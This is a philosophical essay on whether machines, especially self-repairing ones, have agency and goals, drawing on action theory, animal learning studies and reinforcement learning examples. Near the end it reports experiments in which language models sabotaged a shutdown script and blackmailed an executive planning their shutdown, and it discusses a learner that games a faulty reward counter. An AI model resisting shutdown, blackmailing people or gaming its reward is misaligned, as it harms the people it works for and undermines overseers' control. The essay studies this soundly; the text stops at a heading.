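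The nearest existing candidates may be robots with microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electricity. If such a robot gathers its own food, it feeds the bacteria and they power it, so if either fails, both stop. Sims considers the design promising, though so far only the bacteria need to produce themselves. If they starve, they die, but the robot's motors and wheels can run again once someone puts in a new culture.

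Sims declines to say whether an artificial metabolism very unlike the biological kind would give a machine self-concern, and advises against deciding before anyone has built one. That is sensible advice about the metabolism's chemistry, since the argument about own ends doesn't require proteins or cells, but we still need to say what the metabolism would have to do. The premise that machines exist whether or not they perform would not apply to a machine that had to continually rebuild its motors and controller from materials it found itself. To conclude that such a machine had ends of its own, one would still have to answer the objection that the chemical cycle also rebuilds its components, seemingly for nobody's benefit.

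## When an activity is the act of the whole system

Even a living thing with its own ends does not itself perform every process that serves them. When someone walks out of a cinema into sunlight, their pupils narrow and limit the light that reaches the retina. When someone cuts a finger, the blood clots, new skin grows across the gap, and white blood cells track down any bacteria that got in. These processes have functions and compensate for disturbances, but the person doesn't perform them. Healing continues even when someone is asleep or in a coma.

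The verb "do" does not reliably mark the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people cough, sneeze, blink and blush, and in some minimal sense do these things, though they are usually passive throughout. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) separates the question of whether some behaviour is an action from whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have concentrated on the first question because they have mostly studied healthy adults, who obviously can act, but both questions are open for a machine.

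Three machine activities will serve as tests. The first two take place in a robot vacuum cleaner. Its computer needs a steady 5 volts, but the battery voltage falls as the charge runs down, so a *voltage regulator* compares its own output with a reference and adjusts a transistor to cancel any difference. In the second, the robot stops cleaning when its charge falls to 15 per cent and drives to its charger, steering round chairs on the way. In the third, a software manager on a server checks whether other programs, called services, are running and restarts any that have crashed.

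### Intention and guidance

The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed in 1971 that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under some description. In one of his examples, a man deliberately spills what is in his cup, thinking it is tea, when it is actually coffee. He did not intentionally spill coffee, but he did intentionally spill what was in the cup, and these describe the same event, so spilling the coffee was his action. If someone had jogged his arm, the spill would not have been intentional under any description, and it would have been something that happened to him. The narrowing of a pupil is likewise not an action, because it is not intentional under any description.

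On this view, only things with intentions can act. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, notes that Davidson thought animals lack the necessary mental states because they have no language. The same reasoning excludes the regulator, the vacuum cleaner and the software manager. A language-model agent uses language, but Davidson also thought that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be false, so fluent output alone would not meet his condition.

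The restart of a service may still be somebody's act. Davidson held that we can describe an act by its effects, so someone who flips a switch also lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. An engineer who turned on the software manager on Monday may be asleep on Thursday when it restarts the database. On Davidson's account, the engineer kept the database running by turning on the manager, and the manager performed no act.

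Harry Frankfurt objected to this account in a 1978 essay, *The Problem of Action*, with what *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* calls the argument from spiders. A spider walking across a table directly controls its legs. If a boy tied strings to the legs and moved them in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking. The same contrast holds between raising one's arm and having someone else lift it, and Frankfurt thought he could explain it without mentioning intentions. The lecture considers the reply that spiders do have intentions, since some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. But this reply only postpones the problem, because Frankfurt could make the same argument about a woodlouse.

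For Frankfurt, a movement is *purposive* if its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference. The narrowing of a pupil is purposive, but it is not an action, because it is guided by a mechanism in the person, not the person. An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction may leave the controls alone, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to correct it.

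Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* defends this idea against theories that define an action by its mental causes. Those theories have trouble with a case that Davidson himself described. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire caused the movement, but he did not perform it. On Frankfurt's account, this is because he had lost control of his hands.

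Frankfurt's distinction puts the voltage regulator in the same class as the pupil, because the regulator's corrections are purposive but the robot does not guide them. The drive to the charger is harder to classify. A navigation program corrects the robot's course, and Frankfurt gave no general test for when guidance by something inside a creature is guidance by the creature, as it is when nerve cells move the spider's legs. A similar difficulty, which *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls the problem of disappearing agents, arises for causal theories of action. If desires and beliefs cause the movement, it is unclear what is left for the agent to do.

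### Central control

The American philosopher Tyler Burge offers a test that does not require beliefs or intentions. He calls the simplest kind of agency *primitive agency* and extends it to some single-celled organisms. In passages that Pollon quotes, Burge describes action as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, turns its whole body to bring its mouth opening towards food, so its eating counts as action, but the transfer of proteins through its membrane does not. Burge also excludes shivering, coughing and sneezing because he thinks that peripheral systems produce them, even though they are behaviour of the whole animal.

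The drive to the charger does well on this test because the robot has to coordinate stopping its brush, turning its wheels and responding to its sensors. The regulator is a subsystem. The software manager is also only one part of the server, but it coordinates the other programs, so a restart could be a primitive action of the whole server.

Pollon objects that Burge's idea of a centre does not separate actions from other behaviour. Burge suggests that in larger animals the central processes are roughly those the central nervous system controls, but the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing. The nearest equivalent in a single cell is the nucleus, which helps to regulate almost everything the cell does. Yet it does not directly steer a swimming alga, whose course depends on sensors and channels in its membrane. The same problem arises with robots, because an engineer could replace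 the circuit that regulates the motors' voltage with a routine on the main computer. Voltage control would then be as central as steering, but it would be no more an action of the robot than before.

Pollon instead identifies basic agency with moving one's body to the best overall place, given several competing needs. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, typically spends the day in deep, dark water, where fish are less likely to see it, and rises at night to feed. A robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery falls to 15 per cent also moves to a better place, but it does not balance competing needs. A robot that based this decision on its remaining charge, the distance to the charger and the amount of dirty floor would come closer to basic agency in Pollon's sense.

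This proposal excludes the regulator and the software manager because neither travels anywhere. But it cannot cover all agency. Wong counts deliberately reasoning through a problem as an action, and someone can do that without going anywhere.

### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, begin with the agent and not with the action. They take the ordinary idea of an agent to be a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions:

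- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system modulates its coupling with its environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other.
- **Normativity.** This modulation can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

They illustrate the conditions with five cases, of which only the bacterium meets all three.

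| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A kitten has to stay warm to live, so how much warmth is enough depends on its body, but its mother does the warming. Similarly, a surgeon's work can meet the needs of a patient who is not acting at all.

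The second condition was the hardest to define. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either. Apart from a split second at the start, someone diving off a cliff moves much like someone falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on modulation. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, their definition amounts to

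dS/dt = F(S, E; Q),

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q),

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical because each state affects how the other changes. Q stands for all the conditions on this exchange, and p stands for those that the system changes during some limited period. The diver's muscles change p by taking the body off solid ground, and gravity then makes it fall.

The vacuum cleaner plausibly meets this condition. When it stops cleaning, it starts to follow a signal from the charger that did not affect its course before. The regulator may meet it too, if we treat its transistor's resistance as a condition on the exchange and not just as another variable. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this choice is often up to the modeler.

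All three machines fail the other two conditions. To be an individual, a system must be a network of processes that sustain one another and would run down in isolation. This is a version of closure and precariousness. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people often call a robot an agent merely because its parts are joined together and it does something useful for its designer. The machines' norms are also not their own, since engineers chose the 5 volts, the 15 per cent and the rule for restarting services.

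They add that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the whole system's condition acts as an external constraint on that system. On this view, the regulator would be outside the robot's sphere of influence even if the robot were an agent. They leave the status of reflexes open, so their definition does not settle the case of the pupil. Their definition does not require metabolism, since a network of habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain itself.

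### Direction from inside and anticipation

In Babcock and McShea's field theory, larger structures direct the things they surround, and a system has agency to the extent that this direction comes from inside it. The system does not have to produce itself, or even be alive. A rip current that carries a swimmer away from the shore directs the swimmer from outside. Another swimmer heads out to escape noisy children. The noise is also outside, but a desire for quiet directs this swimmer's movements. Babcock and McShea suggest that the desire is a large pattern of brain activity that directs smaller motor centres within it.

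Control here means that changes in one thing reliably show up as changes in another, a definition that comes from Dennett. Someone who throws dice may determine how they land without controlling the result. On this view, even a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotating mass of air directs the eye and the surrounding wall of cloud. A bacterium has more agency, and a beetle has more still because it has more layers of internal control.

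By this measure, outside guidance reduces agency. Babcock and McShea hold that a bacterium has more agency when it swims aimlessly than when it follows a trail of food, and they accept that the aimless one starves. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner would gain agency if it lost the charger's signal and wandered until its battery died. This makes the measure awkward to apply to self-repair, because a repair system generally works better when its sensors guide it closely.

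The regulator has so few layers that its agency would be slight at most. The software manager is hard to assess because a field should physically surround what it directs, and the manager directs the services without surrounding them.

López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation as well as goal-directedness for agency. They cite Ashby's work and Barandiaran and colleagues' three-condition definition as accounts on which restoring a state is enough. This criticism fits a thermostat-like account better than it fits the three-condition definition, which already requires a norm that the system generates itself.

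López-Díaz and Gershenson require *endogenous* anticipation, meaning anticipation that arises from the system's own organisation. They connect it to the different speeds at which the structures that hold a living system together act, decay and regenerate. A further condition, open-endedness, applies to systems that can rebuild the norms and variables that define their future viability.

The regulator responds only after its output has changed, so it does not anticipate anything. The software manager likewise acts only after a crash. A more advanced version might detect that a service's memory use is rising and restart it before the memory runs out.

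The vacuum cleaner leaves for its charger before the battery is empty because its designers looked ahead and set it to leave at 15 per cent. A robot that calculated the charge needed for the trip, and left at 10 per cent from the next room but at 25 per cent from the far end of the house, would make its own prediction. It would still lack the self-regenerating organisation that López-Díaz and Gershenson treat as the basis of agency in living things.

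### Drawing the line somewhere else

Calling the regulator only a part of the robot assumes that the robot is the relevant whole. Suppose an engineer removes the regulator and connects it to a battery on a workbench. Its circuit senses and corrects its output exactly as it did inside the robot, but the whole device now takes part in the correction. What was a process in a part now looks like the behaviour of a whole.

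The objection also applies if we draw the boundary more widely. If we draw it around an automated house, the robot's trip to its charger becomes an internal process, like the flow of blood to a muscle. If whether an activity is an act depends on where we draw the boundary, then calling it an act describes our choice of boundary rather than the machine.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a genuine agent defines its own boundary. They argue that if an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, the observer would need another observer to be an individual, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must exist independently of observers, but not that all agents must be such individuals. Still, their criterion clearly implies that the regulator is not an agent, because its parts don't sustain one another either on the bench or in the robot. The drawback is that the criterion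 also excludes the vacuum cleaner.

Their criterion also allows one individual inside another. A white blood cell maintains itself and changes course in response to chemicals from the bacterium it is chasing. The chase might therefore be an act of the cell, even though the immune response is not an act of the person. However, many of these cells die soon after swallowing bacteria, so the norm the chase serves seems to be the body's survival rather than the cell's.

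Someone who wants to count the robot vacuum cleaner as an agent could appeal to coordination, as Burge does. The regulator adjusts one quantity by one means, wherever we draw the system's boundary, while the robot has to combine several abilities to reach its charger. This reply distinguishes the robot from the regulator, but not from the house, which may coordinate even more. Perhaps it doesn't have to rule out the house, because one event can be the act of both, just as a striker's goal is also the team's.

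Babcock and McShea accept that some boundaries are unclear, and conclude that agency is unclear in the same cases. An ant, for example, may be partly an individual and partly a component of its colony. But the choice of boundary affects their measure of agency even when the boundaries are clear. The charger's signal reduces the robot's agency because it comes from outside the robot. If we count the robot and charger as one system, the same signal is internal direction and adds to that system's agency.

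In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) proposes comparing the agency of a whole with that of its parts, rather than asking whether either is an agent in absolute terms. The comparison starts from what each part normally does, as a ball normally rolls downhill. When parts constrain one another, some get stuck. The whole is more of an agent than its parts if its organisation lets them do better at what they normally do, by giving up a short-term gain for a larger one later.

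The lowest example on this scale is a ball with enough momentum to roll over a small ridge and into a deeper hollow. It goes uphill for a moment and ends up lower than it otherwise would. Watson thinks this is barely agency, because momentum carries so little information about the landscape. An organism is much higher on the scale, because its trillions of cells can survive together for decades on dry land, which single-celled organisms do not normally do.

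The vacuum cleaner also does well in this comparison. Suppose a full battery lasts for 60 minutes of cleaning and the brush, wheels and computer, left to themselves, would run until it was empty. If the robot stops to recharge at 15 per cent, it cleans for 51 minutes instead of 60, but it can then clean for another 51, which makes 102 in all. The regulator never gives anything up for a later gain, so putting it on a bench does not make it more agential than its parts in this sense. The basic software manager doesn't either, but the advanced version does when it briefly interrupts a working service to prevent a crash.

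Watson acknowledges that the result depends on how we define the parts. If the docking program is one of them, that part already makes the sacrifice, and the whole robot may be no more of an agent than its docking program. The boundary problem therefore remains, now between parts inside the machine, although we can get a definite answer by specifying the parts and what they normally do.

The comparison also does not establish where the organisation came from. Watson considers a stricter test, under which a system counts as an agent only if its parts can acquire the useful organisation themselves, without a designer. The vacuum cleaner would fail because its programmers worked out that it was worth giving up nine minutes of cleaning to gain another 51.

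## Repair as a fixed response and repair as a chosen means

The vacuum cleaner's programmers weighed nine lost minutes of cleaning against 51 gained, and the robot only carries out their decision. A machine that did the weighing itself could decide differently on different days. Repair is a good test of this ability because it usually takes time or resources now and brings a benefit later, if at all.

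### A probe with a damaged drill

Suppose a probe on Mars has a damaged drill. It collects 5 samples a day in this condition and would collect 12 a day with the drill repaired. The repair takes four days, during which the probe collects nothing. If the mission has T days left, the probe will collect

12 (T − 4) samples if it repairs the drill,

5T samples if it does not.

With 10 days left, repair yields 72 samples and carrying on yields 50. With 6 days left, repair yields 24 and carrying on yields 30. The two options yield the same number with just under seven days left.

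A probe with the fixed rule "if the drill is damaged, repair it" repairs the drill in both cases. In the second case, the mission ends up with six fewer samples as a result, even if the repair goes perfectly. A probe that selects repair for its results repairs the drill only in the first case. Selecting repair this way is *instrumental selection*, which means producing an output because of what it contributes to a later result.

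We cannot tell from these two cases alone which kind of probe we have, because an engineer could add "but only with at least seven days left" to the fixed rule. We can distinguish the two kinds by changing another number. If the damaged drill still collects 9 samples a day, then with 10 days left, carrying on yields 90 samples and repair yields only 72. A probe with the amended rule still starts the repair, but a probe that compares the totals does not. This test resembles the causal test for agents in *Discovering Agents*.

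We can also make the samples worthless without changing the numbers. Suppose the rocket that was to bring them to Earth has exploded. Repair would still lead to more samples, but nobody could use them. Psychologists have run a similar test on animals since the early 1980s.

### Rats that no longer like the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type that did not depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by making the rats ill with lithium chloride, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome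 Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. They could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because no food arrived. The natural explanation is that they had learned which food the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Illness alone does not explain the result, since the control rats had also been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong.

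Some lever pressing fails this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a particular lever in response to a particular signal. After lithium chloride had put them off the pellets, they still pressed as much as untreated rats while pressing produced no pellets, and less than untreated rats once it produced them again. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training when rewards depended on the number of presses, although long practice is commonly thought to turn goal-directed behaviour into habit.

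Repair is usually an early step towards a result, so experiments on sequences of actions are especially relevant. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order to get sugar solution. Half the rats had to pull first and half to press first. The experimenters then injected some rats with lithium chloride straight after a sugar session, and others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, rats performed the first action less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test.

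An early step toward a result can therefore persist for a while after the result has lost its value. In the same way, a probe might stop collecting worthless samples but still spend four days repairing the drill.

### Dretske's learning requirement

The rats had to learn what the lever did. For Fred Dretske, learning of this kind is what separates action from other behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

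- Internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

For example, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good and learns to eat them. Seeing a red pellet puts its visual system into a certain state, and learning connects that state to pecking. Dretske holds that the state then represents the pellet, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when it is cold and turns on the heater, but its makers, not learning, connected that state to the heater. The makers of the probe with the fixed rule likewise connected its internal state to its response.

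Dennett (1991) questioned this requirement in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. By Butlin's account, he objected that it is unclear why learning has to create the link when evolution or design could create the same one. A quick answer is that thermostats would otherwise be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does assume the verdict Dennett wanted Dretske to justify. A better answer is that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Butlin thinks a full defence would need more, but accepts the requirement in order to raise a different problem.

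Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training algorithm then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training made the pattern produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

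Butlin therefore proposes the *instrumental view*, on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Learning.** A process that involves learning has led it to respond to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time.
- **Sensitivity to instrumental value.** Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this process, and the process functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

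### How a program can learn that repair pays

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a description of the current state, produces an output and gets a number called the reward. The output affects which state comes next, and the program has to learn which outputs bring the most reward in total. Suppose engineers train the probe's program on many simulated missions with a reward of 1 per sample. The state is the drill's condition and the number of days left.

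One common method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the program moves that estimate some way in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Here it is 1, so they count in full.

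Suppose that all the estimates start at zero and that a repair counts as a single step. When the program first tries a repair with 10 days left, it gets no reward and arrives in a state whose estimate is still zero. The error is therefore zero, and the estimate for repair doesn't change. Collecting brings 5 samples on the first day, so it gets a higher estimate. But if the program keeps trying repair now and then, it also learns from collecting with a working drill, and its estimate for having one with 6 days left rises to 6 × 12 = 72. The error after a repair is then positive, and the estimate for repair rises towards 72 as well.

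The estimate for collecting with 10 days left settles at 65, because the best course after a day of collecting is to start the repair a day late, which gives 5 + 60. With 6 days left, the estimates settle at 24 for repair and 30 for collecting. The program now repairs with 10 days left but not with 6, although nobody gave it a rule about when to repair. It does so because of the results of its earlier choices, which is why Butlin counts reinforcement learners as agents.

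Other reinforcement learning methods also qualify. Monte Carlo control plays through whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each choice. R-Max builds its own model by recording what each action leads to, and uses the model to calculate several steps ahead. On Butlin's account, a program becomes an agent gradually as it learns, and remains one if engineers later stop its learning.

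Some similar programs do not qualify as agents. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a program learns which of several options gives the highest reward, but its choice does not change the situation it faces next. The six-legged robot that searches for a new gait after damage is much like this, since it learns about gaits from each trial but still has the same gaits to choose from. The 68-kilogram robot is more plausibly an agent, because reinforcement learning shaped its steps and each step affects where it starts the next one.

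Butlin also excludes a network that engineers train to copy a reinforcement learner. They could train it on a table of states with the correct decision for each, and it would repair with 10 days left and carry on with 6. But its training only compared its outputs with the table and took no account of what those outputs led to. Language models trained only to predict the next word fail for the same reason. Their predictions during training do not affect the text that comes next, so they cannot learn to choose words for their effects. This reason does not apply to models that developers later train by reinforcement on tasks with many steps.

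### Goals and functions on this view

Butlin builds on the selected-effects account of functions. On his account, a feature acquires a function when learning preserves it because of its effects. For example, AlexNet's connections have the function of helping it label pictures. A goal belongs to a whole system and requires a more specific history. A system has a goal only if it came to produce outputs because they led to more reward over an episode. Any system with goals in this sense also has parts with functions, but AlexNet has parts with functions and no goal.

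Training with a reward gives a machine a goal that still depends on the engineers, who chose the reward, but that can differ from their own. Suppose the engineers want samples and reward a probe according to its sample counter, but the damaged drill shakes the counter so that it counts every sample twice. A probe trained under these conditions gets a reward of 10 a day for carrying on without repair, or 100 over 10 days, against 72 for repairing the drill. It learns not to repair the drill and brings back only 50 samples.

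### The adaptive controller and the homeostat

The adaptive controller always acts to reduce its present error. It may seem to learn, because it changes its amplification in response to that error and its output affects the next reading. But if a damaged motor had to run slowly for an hour to recover its strength, the controller would respond to the low speed by driving the motor harder. It cannot give up speed now for more speed later, which is the kind of trade-off the probe faces.

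It is slightly more plausible that the homeostat has learned, since it keeps a setting because of how the magnets behave under it, and Ashby could train it by punishment. But it keeps no record of the settings it has tried, and it responds only to whether a magnet is currently past the limit. If a setting would swing a magnet briefly past 45 degrees and then hold it steady permanently, the switch would move to another setting before the magnet steadied. Both machines lack sensitivity to instrumental value, whether or not either has learned.

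### The planner

The Remote Agent planned with a model that its engineers supplied. Given the two collection rates, the length of the repair and the aim of collecting as many samples as possible, a planner of this kind could easily make the probe's choice. It would repair if that yielded 72 samples against 50 for carrying on, and carry on if repairing yielded 24 against 30. If the operators told it that the samples had become worthless, it would drop the repair from its next plan. Butlin nevertheless says that such planners are not agents, because they have not learned.

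The table compares five ways of controlling the probe. The middle column shows whether the probe would give up the repair as soon as it had information that samples were worthless, without first going through more repairs.

| Controller | Repairs only when it pays | Gives up repair when samples become worthless | Agent for Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | No | No | No |
| Network trained to copy correct decisions | Yes | No | No |
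| Planner with a supplied model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q-learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learner that builds its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Q-learning gives the habit-like result because it stores a single number for repair, which stays high until further experience lowers it. By the standard of the rat experiments, the planner is more goal-directed than the Q-learner, but Butlin counts only the Q-learner as an agent. The two judgements are consistent, because Butlin says that the account is not meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. But "has a goal" again has two meanings here.

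Learning matters because it can correct for the engineers' mistakes. Suppose they were wrong about the repair time and the repair takes eight days. With 10 days left, the planner still calculates that it will get 72 samples, starts the repair and ends up with 24 instead of 50. It will repeat this mistake on every mission. A learner would come to avoid the repair because its choices depend on actual results, while the planner's depend on the engineers' predictions.

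But this is a better reason to call the learner more independent than to deny that the planner selects means. A tourist who catches a bus because the timetable lists it as going to the airport is taking it as a means, even on a first visit and even if the timetable is wrong. The tourist has admittedly learned a great deal about buses and timetables, but if that is what matters, a small change would be enough to make the planner an agent. It could record how long each repair takes and use the average in its next plan, and so learn something about what its actions lead to. If its estimate happened to be four days, as before, it would make the same calculation as the unmodified planner and reach the same decision. It is hard to believe that only the modified planner repairs the drill for the sake of the samples.

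Butlin considers whether reasoning at the moment of choice could replace a history of learning, and objects that this would not distinguish AlexNet from a trained game-playing program, since neither does much reasoning. This shows that reasoning is not necessary, but not that it is insufficient. Butlin also concludes that an agent's dispositions arise from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. Read literally, that would make the planner an agent. The planner clearly performs instrumental selection, so denying that it is an agent depends on the independence requirement, which Butlin only partly defends.

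### Agency as feedback control

For the psychologist Michael Tomasello, the dividing line is how an organism controls its behaviour rather than whether it learns. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) begins with the problem that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. On his account, some organisms have therefore evolved as "feedback control systems that pursue goals". They decide how to pursue their goals in the current situation, then monitor whether their behaviour is working. Tomasello calls them psychological agents and distinguishes several types by how they regulate themselves.

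Tomasello wrote in an earlier book, quoted in emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, that many or most of the goals are "biologically evolved". A newly hatched sea turtle crawling towards the water can therefore have a goal on its first trip. Dretske would not yet count its crawling as an action, because the turtle has not learned anything about the sea.

Tomasello's view is more demanding than the 1943 account of purpose, though both rely on feedback. In the same passage, he includes informed decision-making and self-monitoring in this kind of control. A thermostat compares the temperature with a goal, but it has only one response to a cold room, so it has little to decide. The planner fits the description much better because it has a goal, chooses between repairing and carrying on, and can check whether the repair has worked. Tomasello's definition concerns organisms, and the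 quoted passage refers to their individual psychology, so it does not directly settle the planner's case. But if the pattern of control is what matters, the planner's lack of learning does not disqualify it.

Dretske and Tomasello therefore disagree about whether it matters how a link between state and behaviour arose. The answer determines whether engineers could build a self-repairing machine that is an agent from the start, or only one that might become an agent.

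### Three roles that repair can have

The probe can also show whether repair in a system is a built-in response, a means to something else, or a final end, which the system pursues for its own sake.

A probe that gives up six samples to repair its drill with 6 days left may be following a fixed rule, or it may have an intact drill as a final end. In either case, it is not using repair as a means to more samples. The two kinds of probe would behave differently if the repair arm were bent so that the usual procedure would snap the drill in half. A probe following a fixed rule would start the usual procedure anyway, while one with an intact drill as its final end would look for another procedure or leave the drill alone. The second probe would also go on protecting the drill after the samples had become worthless, when a probe that repaired only to get samples would stop.

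Repair can be a built-in response in a machine and also a means for the engineers who designed it. For example, the engineers of the fixed-rule probe may have chosen its rule because repair usually leads to more samples.

### Why most goals make survival useful

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, even if nobody designed them to. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains the reasoning with a chess computer whose only goal is to win. It cannot win if someone switches it off during the game, so it has a reason to prevent that. The argument can be written out as follows:

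1. A system selects its actions for what they contribute to a goal.
2. It will usually achieve more of that goal if it goes on working than if it stops.
3. Therefore, it will usually select actions that keep it working, if such actions are available and cost little.

A machine can repair itself as a means to another end without fearing death or wishing to live. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares such means-end reasoning to Aristotle's *hypothetical necessity*, in which something is necessary only given an end. In Fourie's view, designers and users impose an AI system's ends from outside, and self-preservation can follow from an imposed end as easily as from any other. Self-preservation is therefore not evidence that a machine has ends of its own.

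The word "usually" matters, as another version of the probe shows. Suppose its drill is sound and collects 12 samples a day, but a coolant leak will destroy the whole probe after six days. Sealing the leak takes one day. If the mission has 10 days left, sealing the leak yields 9 × 12 = 108 samples, while ignoring it yields 72. If the mission ends after six days anyway, sealing the leak yields 60 samples, while ignoring it still yields 72. A probe whose only goal is to collect samples would seal the leak in the first case and let itself break down in the second, because its survival serves that goal only by making more samples possible.

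Omohundro argues that having a goal leads a system to protect itself, but it does not follow that a system that protects itself has a goal. The fixed-rule probe protects itself without choosing actions for their results, and plastic with capsules of resin does so without even following a rule. Self-protection also does not show that survival is a system's final end, because a system that pursues survival as a means to something else will do many of the same things. As with the OpenLife agents, a system may also talk about survival because its instructions describe it as alive. To infer a goal from self-protection, one has to vary what survival leads to and see whether the system's protective behavior changes as a result.

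Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 support part of Omohundro's prediction. Chin reports that in tests by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had more mathematics problems to solve. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. In a simulated company, Anthropic found that several of 16 models from different developers would blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down, though the researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful options. In 2026 Anthropic reported that further training had cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, with newer Claude models at or near zero. These results establish that models given tasks and tools sometimes act to stay in operation without anyone having programmed them to, and that instructions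 and training can greatly reduce this. They leave open whether survival was a final end. The models may not even have been using it as a means, because, as Palisade's researchers suggested, training that rewards correct answers may have taught them to get round obstacles in general. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, which might reflect a concern beyond the current task or a pattern picked up from human writing. A version of the rat experiment would help, in which researchers tell the model that its remaining problems no longer matter and see whether it still disables the script.

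## Whether goals and agency can be read off from behaviour

Telling a language model that its remaining problems no longer matter would show only how its behaviour changes. Someone could accept the result and still ask whether the model really had a goal. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it reliably predicts what it does, so for him this is not a separate question. The 1943 definition of purpose already allowed that an observer "may" interpret behaviour as directed to a goal. Dennett judges such interpretations by how well they predict behaviour.

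### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. The *physical stance* is to use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. The *design stance* is to assume that it will work as designed. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires.

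Any of these methods could have predicted the Remote Agent's behaviour when the camera would not switch off. A physicist could have traced the currents through the computer. An engineer could have used the rule that the program resends a command when the readings show no effect. Someone who knew neither the currents nor the rule could have assumed that the program wanted the camera off and believed it was still on, and so predicted another attempt. This last method needs the least information, but it would have failed when the program deadlocked, because it would have predicted that a program that wanted the engine off and was able to turn it off would do so.

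The intentional stance works poorly for a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* points out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts strong moves. The thermostat falls in between, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

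Self-repair can move a machine towards the AlphaGo end of this range. Few people could predict which gait the six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues will adopt after losing a leg, but it will probably find a fast way to walk. By Dennett's standard, there is therefore a stronger case for attributing a goal to the robot than to the thermostat. The prediction works equally well whether we attribute the goal to the robot or to its designers, so the standard does not determine whose goal it is.

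### Levin's test by intervention

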